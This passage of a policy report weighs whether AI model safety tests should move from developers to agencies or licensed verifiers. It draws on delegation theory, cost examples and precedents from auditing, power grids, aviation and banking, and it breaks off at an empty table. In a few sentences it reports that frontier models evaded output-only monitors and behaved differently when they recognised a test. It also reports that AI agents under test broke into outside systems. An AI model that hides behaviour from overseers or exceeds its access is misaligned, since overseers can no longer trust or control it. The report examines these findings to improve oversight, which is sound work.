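- A capped developer is harder to beat. With a bias of 0.2, the agency's variance would have to be below 0.029 rather than 0.04.
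- The agency can combine its own results with the developer's report, which should reduce its error. How much it gains is uncertain. Harris and Raviv (2005), in *Allocation of Decision-making Authority*, study a chief executive and a division manager who each have private information, and neither tells the other everything.
- Tests cost money, and a catastrophe may be far worse than a squared error implies.

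Nobody can observe *b* or *v* directly either. The rule is more useful for showing what evidence to collect than for producing a number.

Releasing a model is also often closer to a yes-or-no choice than to a point on a scale, which changes the theory. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, find that an uninformed principal follows the agent's recommendation when his bias is small, so keeping the decision and delegating it have the same result. If the bias is large and the principal would reject the project without advice, she rejects everything, which is still better for her than delegation. If she has information of her own, she does better to keep the decision and listen to the agent. This is more favourable to an agency than the variance rule, but in the paper the principal's signal is as good as the agent's, and few agencies could claim that about a frontier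 model.

One option is to require both the developer and the agency to approve a release. Garfagnini and colleagues find that joint approval does worse than delegation, because the agent becomes less careful when he knows that the principal must also agree. Dessein likewise found that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict of interest is extreme. However, by Garfagnini and colleagues' account, Anthony Marino showed in 2007 that a veto can beat delegation even when the bias is small, because it deters some bad proposals. Catastrophic risk may well be one of Dessein's extreme cases, so these results don't rule out an agency veto over AI releases, but they do suggest that a developer's standards could slip once an agency starts checking its work.

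In a 2000 working paper, an early version of the same article, Dessein also gives an important role to intermediaries, who can limit the principal's loss of control while keeping enough communication. An outside verifier could be such an intermediary if its aims lay between the developer's and the public's.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Squared errors are a poor description of a disaster. A second illustration counts the two mistakes a tester can make, which are missing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one. The expected cost per model is

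*F* + *q·m·H* + (1 − *q*)·*f·D*

where *F* is the cost of testing, *q* the chance that the model is dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous models the tester misses, *H* the harm from a missed one, *f* the share of safe models it wrongly holds back and *D* the cost of that delay. All the figures below are invented, and the money is in millions of dollars.

Suppose that *q* is 0.02, *H* is 10,000 and *D* is 200. For the developer, *F* is 5, *m* is 0.30 and *f* is 0.05. For the agency, *F* is 15, *m* is 0.20 and *f* is 0.10. The agency spends more on testing and delays more safe models, but it misses fewer dangerous ones.

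- Developer: 5 + 60 + 9.8 = 74.8
- Agency: 15 + 40 + 19.6 = 74.6

The agency's advantage over the developer is only $0.2 million per model. It reduces expected harm by $20 million, but adds $10 million in testing costs and $9.8 million in delay costs. The two would break even if the harm were $9.9 billion. The developer would be ahead if the agency missed 21% of dangerous models instead of 20%.

| Case | Developer decides | Agency decides | Agency's advantage |
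|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 74.8 | 74.6 | 0.2 |
| Harm doubled to 20,000 | 134.8 | 114.6 | 20.2 |
| Agency understaffed, missing 35% | 74.8 | 104.6 | −29.8 |
| Understaffed agency and doubled harm | 134.8 | 174.6 | −39.8 |

Higher stakes favour whichever tester misses fewer dangerous models. In the last row, doubling the harm makes a strong case for a competent agency and makes the case for an understaffed one even worse. The risks are often said to be too serious to leave to companies, but that argument is incomplete because an agency might miss more dangerous models than the developer does. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for auditing.

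Some of the gain may be possible without transferring the test to the agency. A developer's miss rate can be high because its test is weak or because its pass mark is lenient. Suppose a stricter pass mark on the developer's own test lowered its miss rate to 20% and raised its false alarm rate to 10%, the same as the agency's. The cost would be 5 + 40 + 19.6 = 64.6, which is 10 less than a full transfer. The agency would then only need to set the standard, as long as it could tell whether the developer ran the test honestly.

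The government could also have both the developer and the agency test each model, and hold back any that either one flags. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 6% of dangerous models and wrongly delay 14.5% of safe ones. The cost falls to about 60.4, lower than with either tester alone. But if the developer flags only models that the agency also flags, the cost is 79.6, higher than with either alone. A second tester is therefore most valuable when it uses different methods rather than repeating the developer's tests.

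The miss rates are hard to estimate. To tell a 30% rate from a 20% one with the usual statistical confidence, each tester would have to examine roughly 300 dangerous cases. Far too few frontier models have been released to provide that many, so testers would need artificial cases, such as models that researchers have given a hidden ability.

### When to make the switch

Even if an agency would eventually do better, transferring control to it has one-off costs, such as recruitment, secure computers and a period when both sides do the same work. Suppose these come to $20 million. With the starting figures, the agency saves $0.2 million per model and would need 100 models to recover the cost. If the harm were doubled, the agency would recover the cost with the first model.

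An agency may also get better only by testing models. If so, it will never become skilled if Congress waits for it to improve before giving it any to test. Suppose its miss rate starts at 35% and falls by 5 percentage points with each model it tests until it reaches 15%. If it takes over immediately, it does worse than the developer on the first three models, by a total of $59.4 million. It does slightly better on the fourth and saves $10.2 million on each one after that, so it doesn't make up the early losses until the tenth model, even without counting the switching cost.

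It would be cheaper for the agency to learn by testing models before it has the power to decide. It could test the first three models while the developer still made the decisions, at a cost of $45 million in extra testing, and take over at the fourth. Its findings might also help the developer. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who has given up authority makes less effort to become informed. An agency in a long advisory phase could let its skills decline, or lose its budget to a body with more urgent work. A fixed date for reviewing its powers would help to prevent that.

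Waiting can be worthwhile if it brings information. Suppose the developers release one model a year for five years, and the harm from a missed danger is equally likely to be 5,000 or 20,000. The agency's miss rate is its original 20%, switching costs $20 million, and Congress can return authority to the developer at no further cost.

If everyone will know the true harm after a year, transferring control now has an expected gain of $25.6 million. Waiting a year and transferring only if the harm proves high has an expected gain of $30.4 million, even after counting the extra risk in the first year. If nobody learns anything during the year, transferring now is better, because it gains $6 million and transferring next year gains $0.8 million. A legislature that wants to wait should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and who will find it out.

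Replacing the developer's judgement unnecessarily and waiting too long to replace it are both mistakes that can be hard to undo. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) describes this problem in environmental policy, where a government cannot recover the cost of an unnecessary regulation and cannot reverse some of the damage if it acts too late. For AI, waiting too long seems worse when the harm could be catastrophic, but stepping in unnecessarily still matters because governments rarely close agencies they have built.

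*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that nobody can scale back down. People learn about it both by scaling it up, which is risky because it can't be undone, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to expand. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology over time if it were in control and had only its own information, and caps the firm at that level. The cap rises as new information arrives, and the firm may always expand more slowly.

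Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences they consider. If even an over-keen firm holds back, its caution leaves room to stop later if bad news arrives. The limit resembles Holmström's cap, but its level changes over time. An agency can usefully apply it before it can judge every AI model better than the developer. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo's economic model has only one firm, so it leaves out competition between developers and between countries. The regulator must also be able to see how far the technology has advanced.

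A government could also let developers release models without approval and keep the power to stop them afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Because stopping a project midway does harm too, the principal (here, the government) does it only when the loss from letting the project continue is large. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model from sale works roughly this way. This approach cannot work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. An agency has to be ready to decide on such models before release, or its decision will have little effect.

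Lawmakers should define what triggers a transfer of authority before one is needed. In a crisis, an agency has little time to investigate and is more likely to approve what it receives. A regulator may also lose the will to act as a technology spreads, which Koh and Sanguanmoo give as one reason a planned policy can fail. Their speed limit avoids this problem because the regulator never gains by departing from it. A transfer of authority lacks that protection, since by the time it is due, customers may depend on the model and its developer may have more influence. Agreeing on a trigger is also easier while nobody knows which company will meet it first.

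A trigger set early may go out of date, so it makes sense to fix the kind of evidence and the procedure in law and let a public body update the numbers. Developers will also adjust to the trigger, perhaps by rushing a release before a deadline. The cost example suggests that control should move only when the possible harm is large enough and the agency would miss fewer dangerous models than the developer. The bills in Congress treat these two conditions differently. The harm may become large enough well before the agency is ready, so lawmakers need to decide in advance what happens then. They could limit release while the developer keeps running the tests.

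## Starting with developer-run tests and outside verifiers

Developers already run most of the tests, so a plan for moving authority has to specify how long they should continue and who should check their work in the meantime. Most American proposals would have an outside verifier do the checking. There is now some evidence on developer testing from the safety frameworks and test results AI companies have published for several years, and on outside verifiers from other industries, where private auditors have long worked for the firms they audit.

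### Why start with the developer

A developer can test its own model halfway through training, retrain a copy to see whether a hidden ability comes out, and search the training data for leaked test questions. Few outsiders can do these things, and a tester who sees only the model's inputs and outputs can do none of them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, cite researchers who have argued that such limited access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

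Developers can also test sooner and more often. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) says that companies adjust their models' weights almost weekly. An outside body that needed two weeks to test each version would never catch up. Many of the changes are too small to need a full set of tests, but somebody has to decide which ones need it, and usually only the developer sees them all.

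The companies also employ most of the people who could do this work. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. She uses these figures to argue for independent research institutes with their own computers and stable funding. The figures support her conclusion, but they also mean developers will have to do much of the testing until somebody pays for those institutes.

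Testing methods are also changing too fast to write into a statute. Ball points out that many legal thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large developers in California publish a framework, as a way to ease the dilemma of regulating too early or too late. The law lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose evidence about it, and gives public bodies some ways to verify their claims.

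The immaturity of the science is a much weaker reason to trust the developer's results. Vishwarupe and colleagues collect several findings that should worry readers of safety reports. When researchers compare how often attacks on different models succeed, the results can depend more on how they measured success than on how good the attacks were. In one study, some frontier models fooled every automated monitor that looked only at their outputs. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of scientists, found that models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A company relies on these same methods when it declares its model below a danger threshold.

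### The record of developer-run evaluation

Vishwarupe and colleagues count twelve leading companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons, but the developer doesn't need anyone's approval to make the change.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how much a company can change on its own. The earlier version pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The new version, in effect from 24 February, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this change,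 since one company's pause does little good if a less careful rival takes its place. But every company in a close race could make the same argument, and then none of them would pause.

Under the revision, Anthropic promised less about what it would do but disclosed more. Regular risk reports became a central part of the policy, and the April version commits Anthropic to publish them with few redactions and to give outside reviewers a fuller private copy. Anthropic would have passed a compliance check before and after the change, as long as it followed the version in force. Only an adequacy check would have assessed whether the new promise was good enough, and no outside body had the power to make a binding one.

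Outside reviewers have mostly found that companies publish more about their intentions than about their evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, which they published as American and European deadlines approached, but finds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decision. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so its grades come from an interested party. Still, the timing suggests that a legal duty to publish gets companies to write more down, even when the law leaves the content to them.

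The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100. By one weighted measure, the main developers' scores fell 9 points in a year. Six of them, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models. No developer adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from that data. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company that discloses little may still test its models well, but outsiders have no good way to check.

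Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is probably the strongest example in favour of developer-run evaluation. The company held the model back from general release because of its cyber abilities, which shows that a developer's concerns about its own product can lead it to give up revenue. It also published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies, including the British AI Security Institute, evaluated the model. But Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report and relied largely on internal methods to measure the model's abilities. Hatheway objects that the public was depending on the discretion of a few executives. That objection seems right, and the February revision two months earlier had shown how quickly those executives can change the rules they follow.

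### How the outside-verifier model works

The outside-verifier model keeps the tests close to the developer and gives another private body the job of checking them. In its standard form, it has five steps:

1. The state sets the outcome it wants, such as a ceiling on the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.
2. A public agency licenses private verifiers that have the expertise and independence to assess that outcome.
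3. Each developer chooses a licensed verifier and pays it.
4. The verifier turns the outcome into detailed requirements and tests, examines the developer, and decides whether to certify it.
5. The agency checks the verifiers' work and withdraws the licence of any that certify developers too easily.

The state sets a broad standard, the verifier designs the tests and judges the results, and either the developer or the verifier can run the tests. The government needs far fewer specialists than if it tested every model itself, but it still needs enough to recognise a bad verifier.

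Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). Governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the required outcomes. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better regulatory methods than a legislature could specify in advance.

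Their system depends on the state being able to measure the outcome. If the outcome is the number of fraud complaints per million users, an agency can see within months which regulator's customers do badly. Catastrophes are too rare to help compare regulators, just as they are too rare to help compare state rules, and a lax regulator could attract more customers before one occurs. For the gravest risks, the agency would have to examine the verifiers' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the system was supposed to let it do without.

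In Ball's version, a developer may opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorised, which checks whether the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer gets protection from tort liability (civil claims for damages) when customers misuse its models. Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to win business. He would have them oversee the whole company rather than individual models, because models change so often. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

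The more a developer fears being sued, the more likely it is to join. Suppose, with invented figures, that certification and the extra safeguards cost $20 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $30 million a year in claims over misuse will join, and one that expects to pay $10 million will stay out. Nobody knows what courts will award in such cases, so legislators would be offering a benefit of unknown size. People harmed by a certified model would also lose a claim against its developer, so a lenient certificate would be worse than none.

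### What Connecticut and California have enacted

Connecticut has begun the most direct trial of the model. Its spring 2026 AI law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A company with a certificate would be in a stronger position in court but would still face liability, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Virginia has only directed a state commission to study the idea.

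The same essay wrongly says that SB 813, California's verifier bill, failed in this year's session. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, and it is now Chapter 179 of the year's statutes, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill tracker in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) has the same chapter number and date.

The bill changed a great deal before it became law. The Institute for Law & AI describes a version that would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The June version would have created a state AI standards and safety commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The final law includes neither the liability shield nor the commission. It requires the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, to write the criteria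 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under those standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. It lets the assessed company pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

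Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with Californian law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the main conditions are that auditors may not review their own earlier work, must keep their records for at least ten years, and may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. AB 1405 mainly regulates compliance checks, while the IVO designation comes closer to covering adequacy because it requires expertise in assessing the risks themselves.

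Newsom soon brought the dates forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the auditor registry. The order also calls for advice on measures that go well beyond the new laws, including requiring large developers to have IVOs working on their premises.

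The agency published its report in November. Hadfield was one of its four outside advisers, which gave her a chance to shape a real version of her own proposal. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. California and Connecticut now have rules for verifiers but very little evidence about how well verifiers work.

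### When the developer chooses and pays

Under most of these schemes, the developer picks and pays the verifier. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. She asks what they avoid saying as a result. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to the station's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

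Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. An experiment with pollution auditors in India gives a better idea of how much of the problem would go away under different rules.

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test a reform of this system. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers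 made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to measure pollution again at a random selection of plants, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their reports.

The old system produced false reports on a large scale. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, or fine airborne matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

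Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had changed the incentives than at the plants that still paid them directly, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms. The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

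This is the best evidence available on the choose-and-pay problem, but it has two main limits when applied to AI. First, the researchers made their changes together, so the main comparison doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks. Second, they could check a reading directly by putting another probe in the same chimney. An AI agency has no such direct measurement, so its back-checks would need to use different tests from the verifier's, or models with a deliberately hidden ability.

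### Assignment, pooled fees or insurance

A verifier has a financial reason to be honest only if it expects to lose more from a false report than from a candid one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a verifier earns $2 million a year from each developer and expects to keep each one for five years. If an unfavourable report creates a 50% chance that the developer will leave, the verifier's expected loss from candour is $5 million. A false clean report costs it nothing unless the state finds out and withdraws its licence. If the verifier has four clients, the licence is worth $40 million, so it gains from honesty only if the state catches more than one false report in eight. If it has one client, the licence is worth $10 million, and the state would have to catch more than half. Frontier AI has so few developers that it is uncomfortably close to the single-client case.

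If the state assigns the verifiers, and a developer's complaints don't affect later assignments, a verifier no longer loses business by being candid. Even a modest chance of a back-check should then be enough to keep it honest. California's November report says the state should consider this arrangement. The practical difficulty is finding enough verifiers. A biosecurity group can't examine a model's cyber abilities, and choosing at random between two verifiers has little value. The state could assign specialists only within their fields and rotate them where it has a choice, but some tests may have only one qualified verifier.

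Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. Developers would then no longer pay their verifiers directly. But if the fund pays whichever verifier the developer chooses, an unfavourable report still costs the verifier as much as before. The fund therefore needs an independent body to appoint verifiers, as the Gujarat researchers did. Unlike independent appointment alone, a fund could also pay for new verifiers to train staff and build tests before they have any customers.

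The Institute for Law & AI prefers mandatory liability insurance. Because insurers pay when harm occurs, they have a financial incentive to assess a developer's risk accurately. They could demand tests, set conditions or charge more for a reckless release. A developer may still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose money in the long run.

Insurance suits frequent, moderate losses better than rare disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm and the insurer's payout is capped at $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to insist on a $30 million safeguard, even one that removed the danger entirely. Insurers also have almost no history of large AI losses to base premiums on. And they have a reason to check a developer's safety only if courts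 hold developers liable, so Ball's plan to protect developers from claims over misuse would weaken that reason.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What a lenient checker could lose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires a verifier | Developer | Developer | Its licence | The verifier wants repeat business |
| State assigns a verifier | State | Developer, at a set fee | Its licence | Too few qualified verifiers |
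| Fee pool | Developer or an independent body | Companies, perhaps with governments | Its licence | Little effect if the developer still chooses |
| Mandatory insurance | Developer chooses an insurer | Developer, through premiums | The insurer's own money, up to the policy limit | Disasters larger than any policy |

For catastrophic risks, assignment with back-checks looks like the best of these, and a pool is a sensible way to pay for it. Insurance could also be useful for ordinary harms such as fraud.

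All four arrangements share a weakness if the law requires them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Assessors can then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks nearly the opposite, that strong legal requirements prevent testing for show. Both effects are plausible, which is a reason to make the basic tests compulsory and leave room for voluntary work beyond them.

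### Evaluators inside the companies

While legislators debated licensing, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay on 12 September, after a summer in which AI agents under test had broken into outside computer systems. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. That September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups and give them full editorial control and the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

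Anthropic has since acted on its promise, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

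METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Earlier that week, however, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. METR had also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits on access.

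Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and in October only METR was in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but don't have employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI had promised a matching arrangement but had not yet put it in place by mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

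Embedding deals well with the shortage of information, because evaluators who can talk to staff and read internal records may notice a test that went wrong or a concern left out of the published report. It does less to make evaluators independent. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR, wrote the categories for redaction and could end the arrangement. Hatheway wrote in May that METR also receives computing credits from the labs it works with. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's condition that evaluators should not depend on it financially.

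The White House accord, which the president and six companies signed on 29 September, is broader and vaguer. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

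The word "auditor" is vague. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and the two can do very different jobs. A firm that audits internal controls might confirm that the right managers signed the right forms before a release, without judging whether the model was dangerous. All six companies could therefore meet the 31 December deadline with six incompatible kinds of audit.

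California could turn the companies' pledges into a duty by requiring large developers to admit licensed verifiers. A company could then no longer stop the checks when it disliked the findings. But it would keep much of its influence over the findings unless the state also chose the verifier.

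## What moved testing authority to central bodies in other industries

Accountants, power companies, aircraft makers, rating agencies and banks have all lost some control over how others check their work. In each case, a central body gained power over standards, judgements or penalties but did not take over every function. Industry usually continued to run the tests.

### Company audits after Enron

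Public companies in the United States must have an outside auditor check their accounts. According to Pallais's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), began setting the rules for these audits in the 1930s. After congressional hearings in the 1970s, the AICPA added peer review, in which audit firms examined one another's work.

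The SEC Historical Society traces the pressure for independent oversight to the collapse of Westec, a Houston oil and mining company, in 1965. Congress acted only after much larger failures, the bankruptcies of the energy company Enron in December 2001 and the telecoms company WorldCom in July 2002. That month, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board opened in January 2003.

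The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. Private firms still run the audits, and the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor, although the act gave that choice to a committee of its directors. An outside-verifier scheme for AI would be similar if the licensing agency regularly re-examined the verifiers' work.

The board is a nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approves its rules and standards (Center for Audit Quality, 2021) and its budget.

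Companies complained that audits under an early standard on internal controls cost more than they were worth, and the PCAOB replaced the standard after three years. According to the SEC Historical Society, the dispute turned political opinion against the board. The society's *Auditing the Auditors* reports that Senator Paul Sarbanes still said ten years on that auditing had improved significantly and that most of the profession agreed, though he was judging a law he had co-written.

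In 2024, the PCAOB inspected 232 firms and 930 audits, according to a critique by one of its board members for the Cato Institute. The board member points out that inspectors have been finding more deficiencies while fewer companies have had to correct their published accounts, and concludes that the inspections measure paperwork rather than audit quality. That conclusion may be right, but corrections would also fall if inspections made auditors more careful, so the two trends alone don't establish it.

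The board has recently lost some of its independence. Its chair resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, and the SEC later appointed a new board and cut the budget by nearly 10%, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). Thomson Reuters reported that the fee that funds the board fell by 18.4%. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* quotes the SEC's chief accountant, who suggested that inspectors look more at firms' quality systems and less at individual audits. That would save money, but inspectors would see less of the audit work. The Cato writer would have Congress merge the board into the SEC within three years.

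### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

American power companies wrote their own reliability rules for nearly 40 years. After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, they founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It published standards for running the grid but could not fine a company that ignored them.

On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force of the two governments found that companies had broken the voluntary rules of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), and its first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory. Reliability bills had been stuck in Congress since the late 1990s. The blackout led Congress to pass one as part of the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

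The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC as the national reliability organisation in 2006. The first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout.

Congress kept NERC, the industry's own body, and put a federal regulator, FERC, over it. NERC still drafts the standards, and industry members vote on them. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to propose one, but cannot write one itself. The power companies still run the grid and collect most of the evidence about how it performs. NERC and its regional partners audit the companies and can fine them more than $1 million a day, subject to FERC's review.

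The new system was slow to deal with a different problem, power plants failing in cold weather. In February 2011, a freeze shut down plants in Texas, and federal staff recommended better preparation for winter. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Ten years later, another freeze cut off power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August, and they took effect in 2023. The delay was partly FERC's fault, because it could have ordered a standard in 2011, but leaving the drafting to the industry made it easier to wait.

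### Aircraft after the 737 MAX

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated authority to manufacturers and later took part of it back. The FAA has the legal power to certify every new American aircraft design, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. A 2005 rule extended this by letting the agency authorise a whole unit inside a company, whose members the company selected. Boeing had such a unit when it developed the 737 MAX.

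The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. An international panel that the FAA convened found that the agency had known too little about the software to assess it independently. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority over the design but little real authority.

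In November 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. A law passed in December 2020 requires the agency to approve each member of the company units that act on its behalf. The law also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Boeing still designs and runs most of the tests.

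These reforms addressed the failure that had just happened. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because bolts were missing, an error in manufacturing rather than design. The FAA then capped production. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

### Rating agencies and large banks in the European Union

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay. Until 2009, the EU left them largely to a voluntary code. After they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis, the EU required the agencies to register with national supervisors. In July 2011, almost three years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the EU moved their supervision to the new European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

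The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can register, inspect and fine credit rating agencies, but EU law forbids it to interfere with the content of ratings or the methods behind them. The agencies still design and run the equivalent of the safety test, and most borrowers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them. ESMA's first fine, in 2015, was €30,000, a small penalty for a large business, which shows that a central body with the formal power to punish may still pose little threat.

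The shift to a central body went further in banking. By 2012, bank failures were adding to several governments' debts, and national supervisors had lost credibility because they seemed reluctant to step in. Euro-area leaders agreed in June 2012 to give the European Central Bank (ECB) a supervisory role, which it took up in November 2014. Before then, the ECB and national authorities examined the accounts of 130 banks and found that 25 had been short of capital, by €25 billion in total.

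The ECB directly supervises the most important banks, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets. It inspects them, assesses their condition and can withdraw their licences. National supervisors still supervise smaller banks and provide much of the staff for the ECB's teams. National governments also keep some authority over large banks that fail. When the ECB declared two banks in north-eastern Italy to be failing in 2017, the Italian government wound them up under national law and committed up to €17 billion of public money.

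The times in the table run from Enron's bankruptcy, the 2003 blackout, the second MAX crash, Lehman's failure and the June 2012 agreement.

| Case | Main authority before | Trigger | Functions that moved | What stayed behind | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
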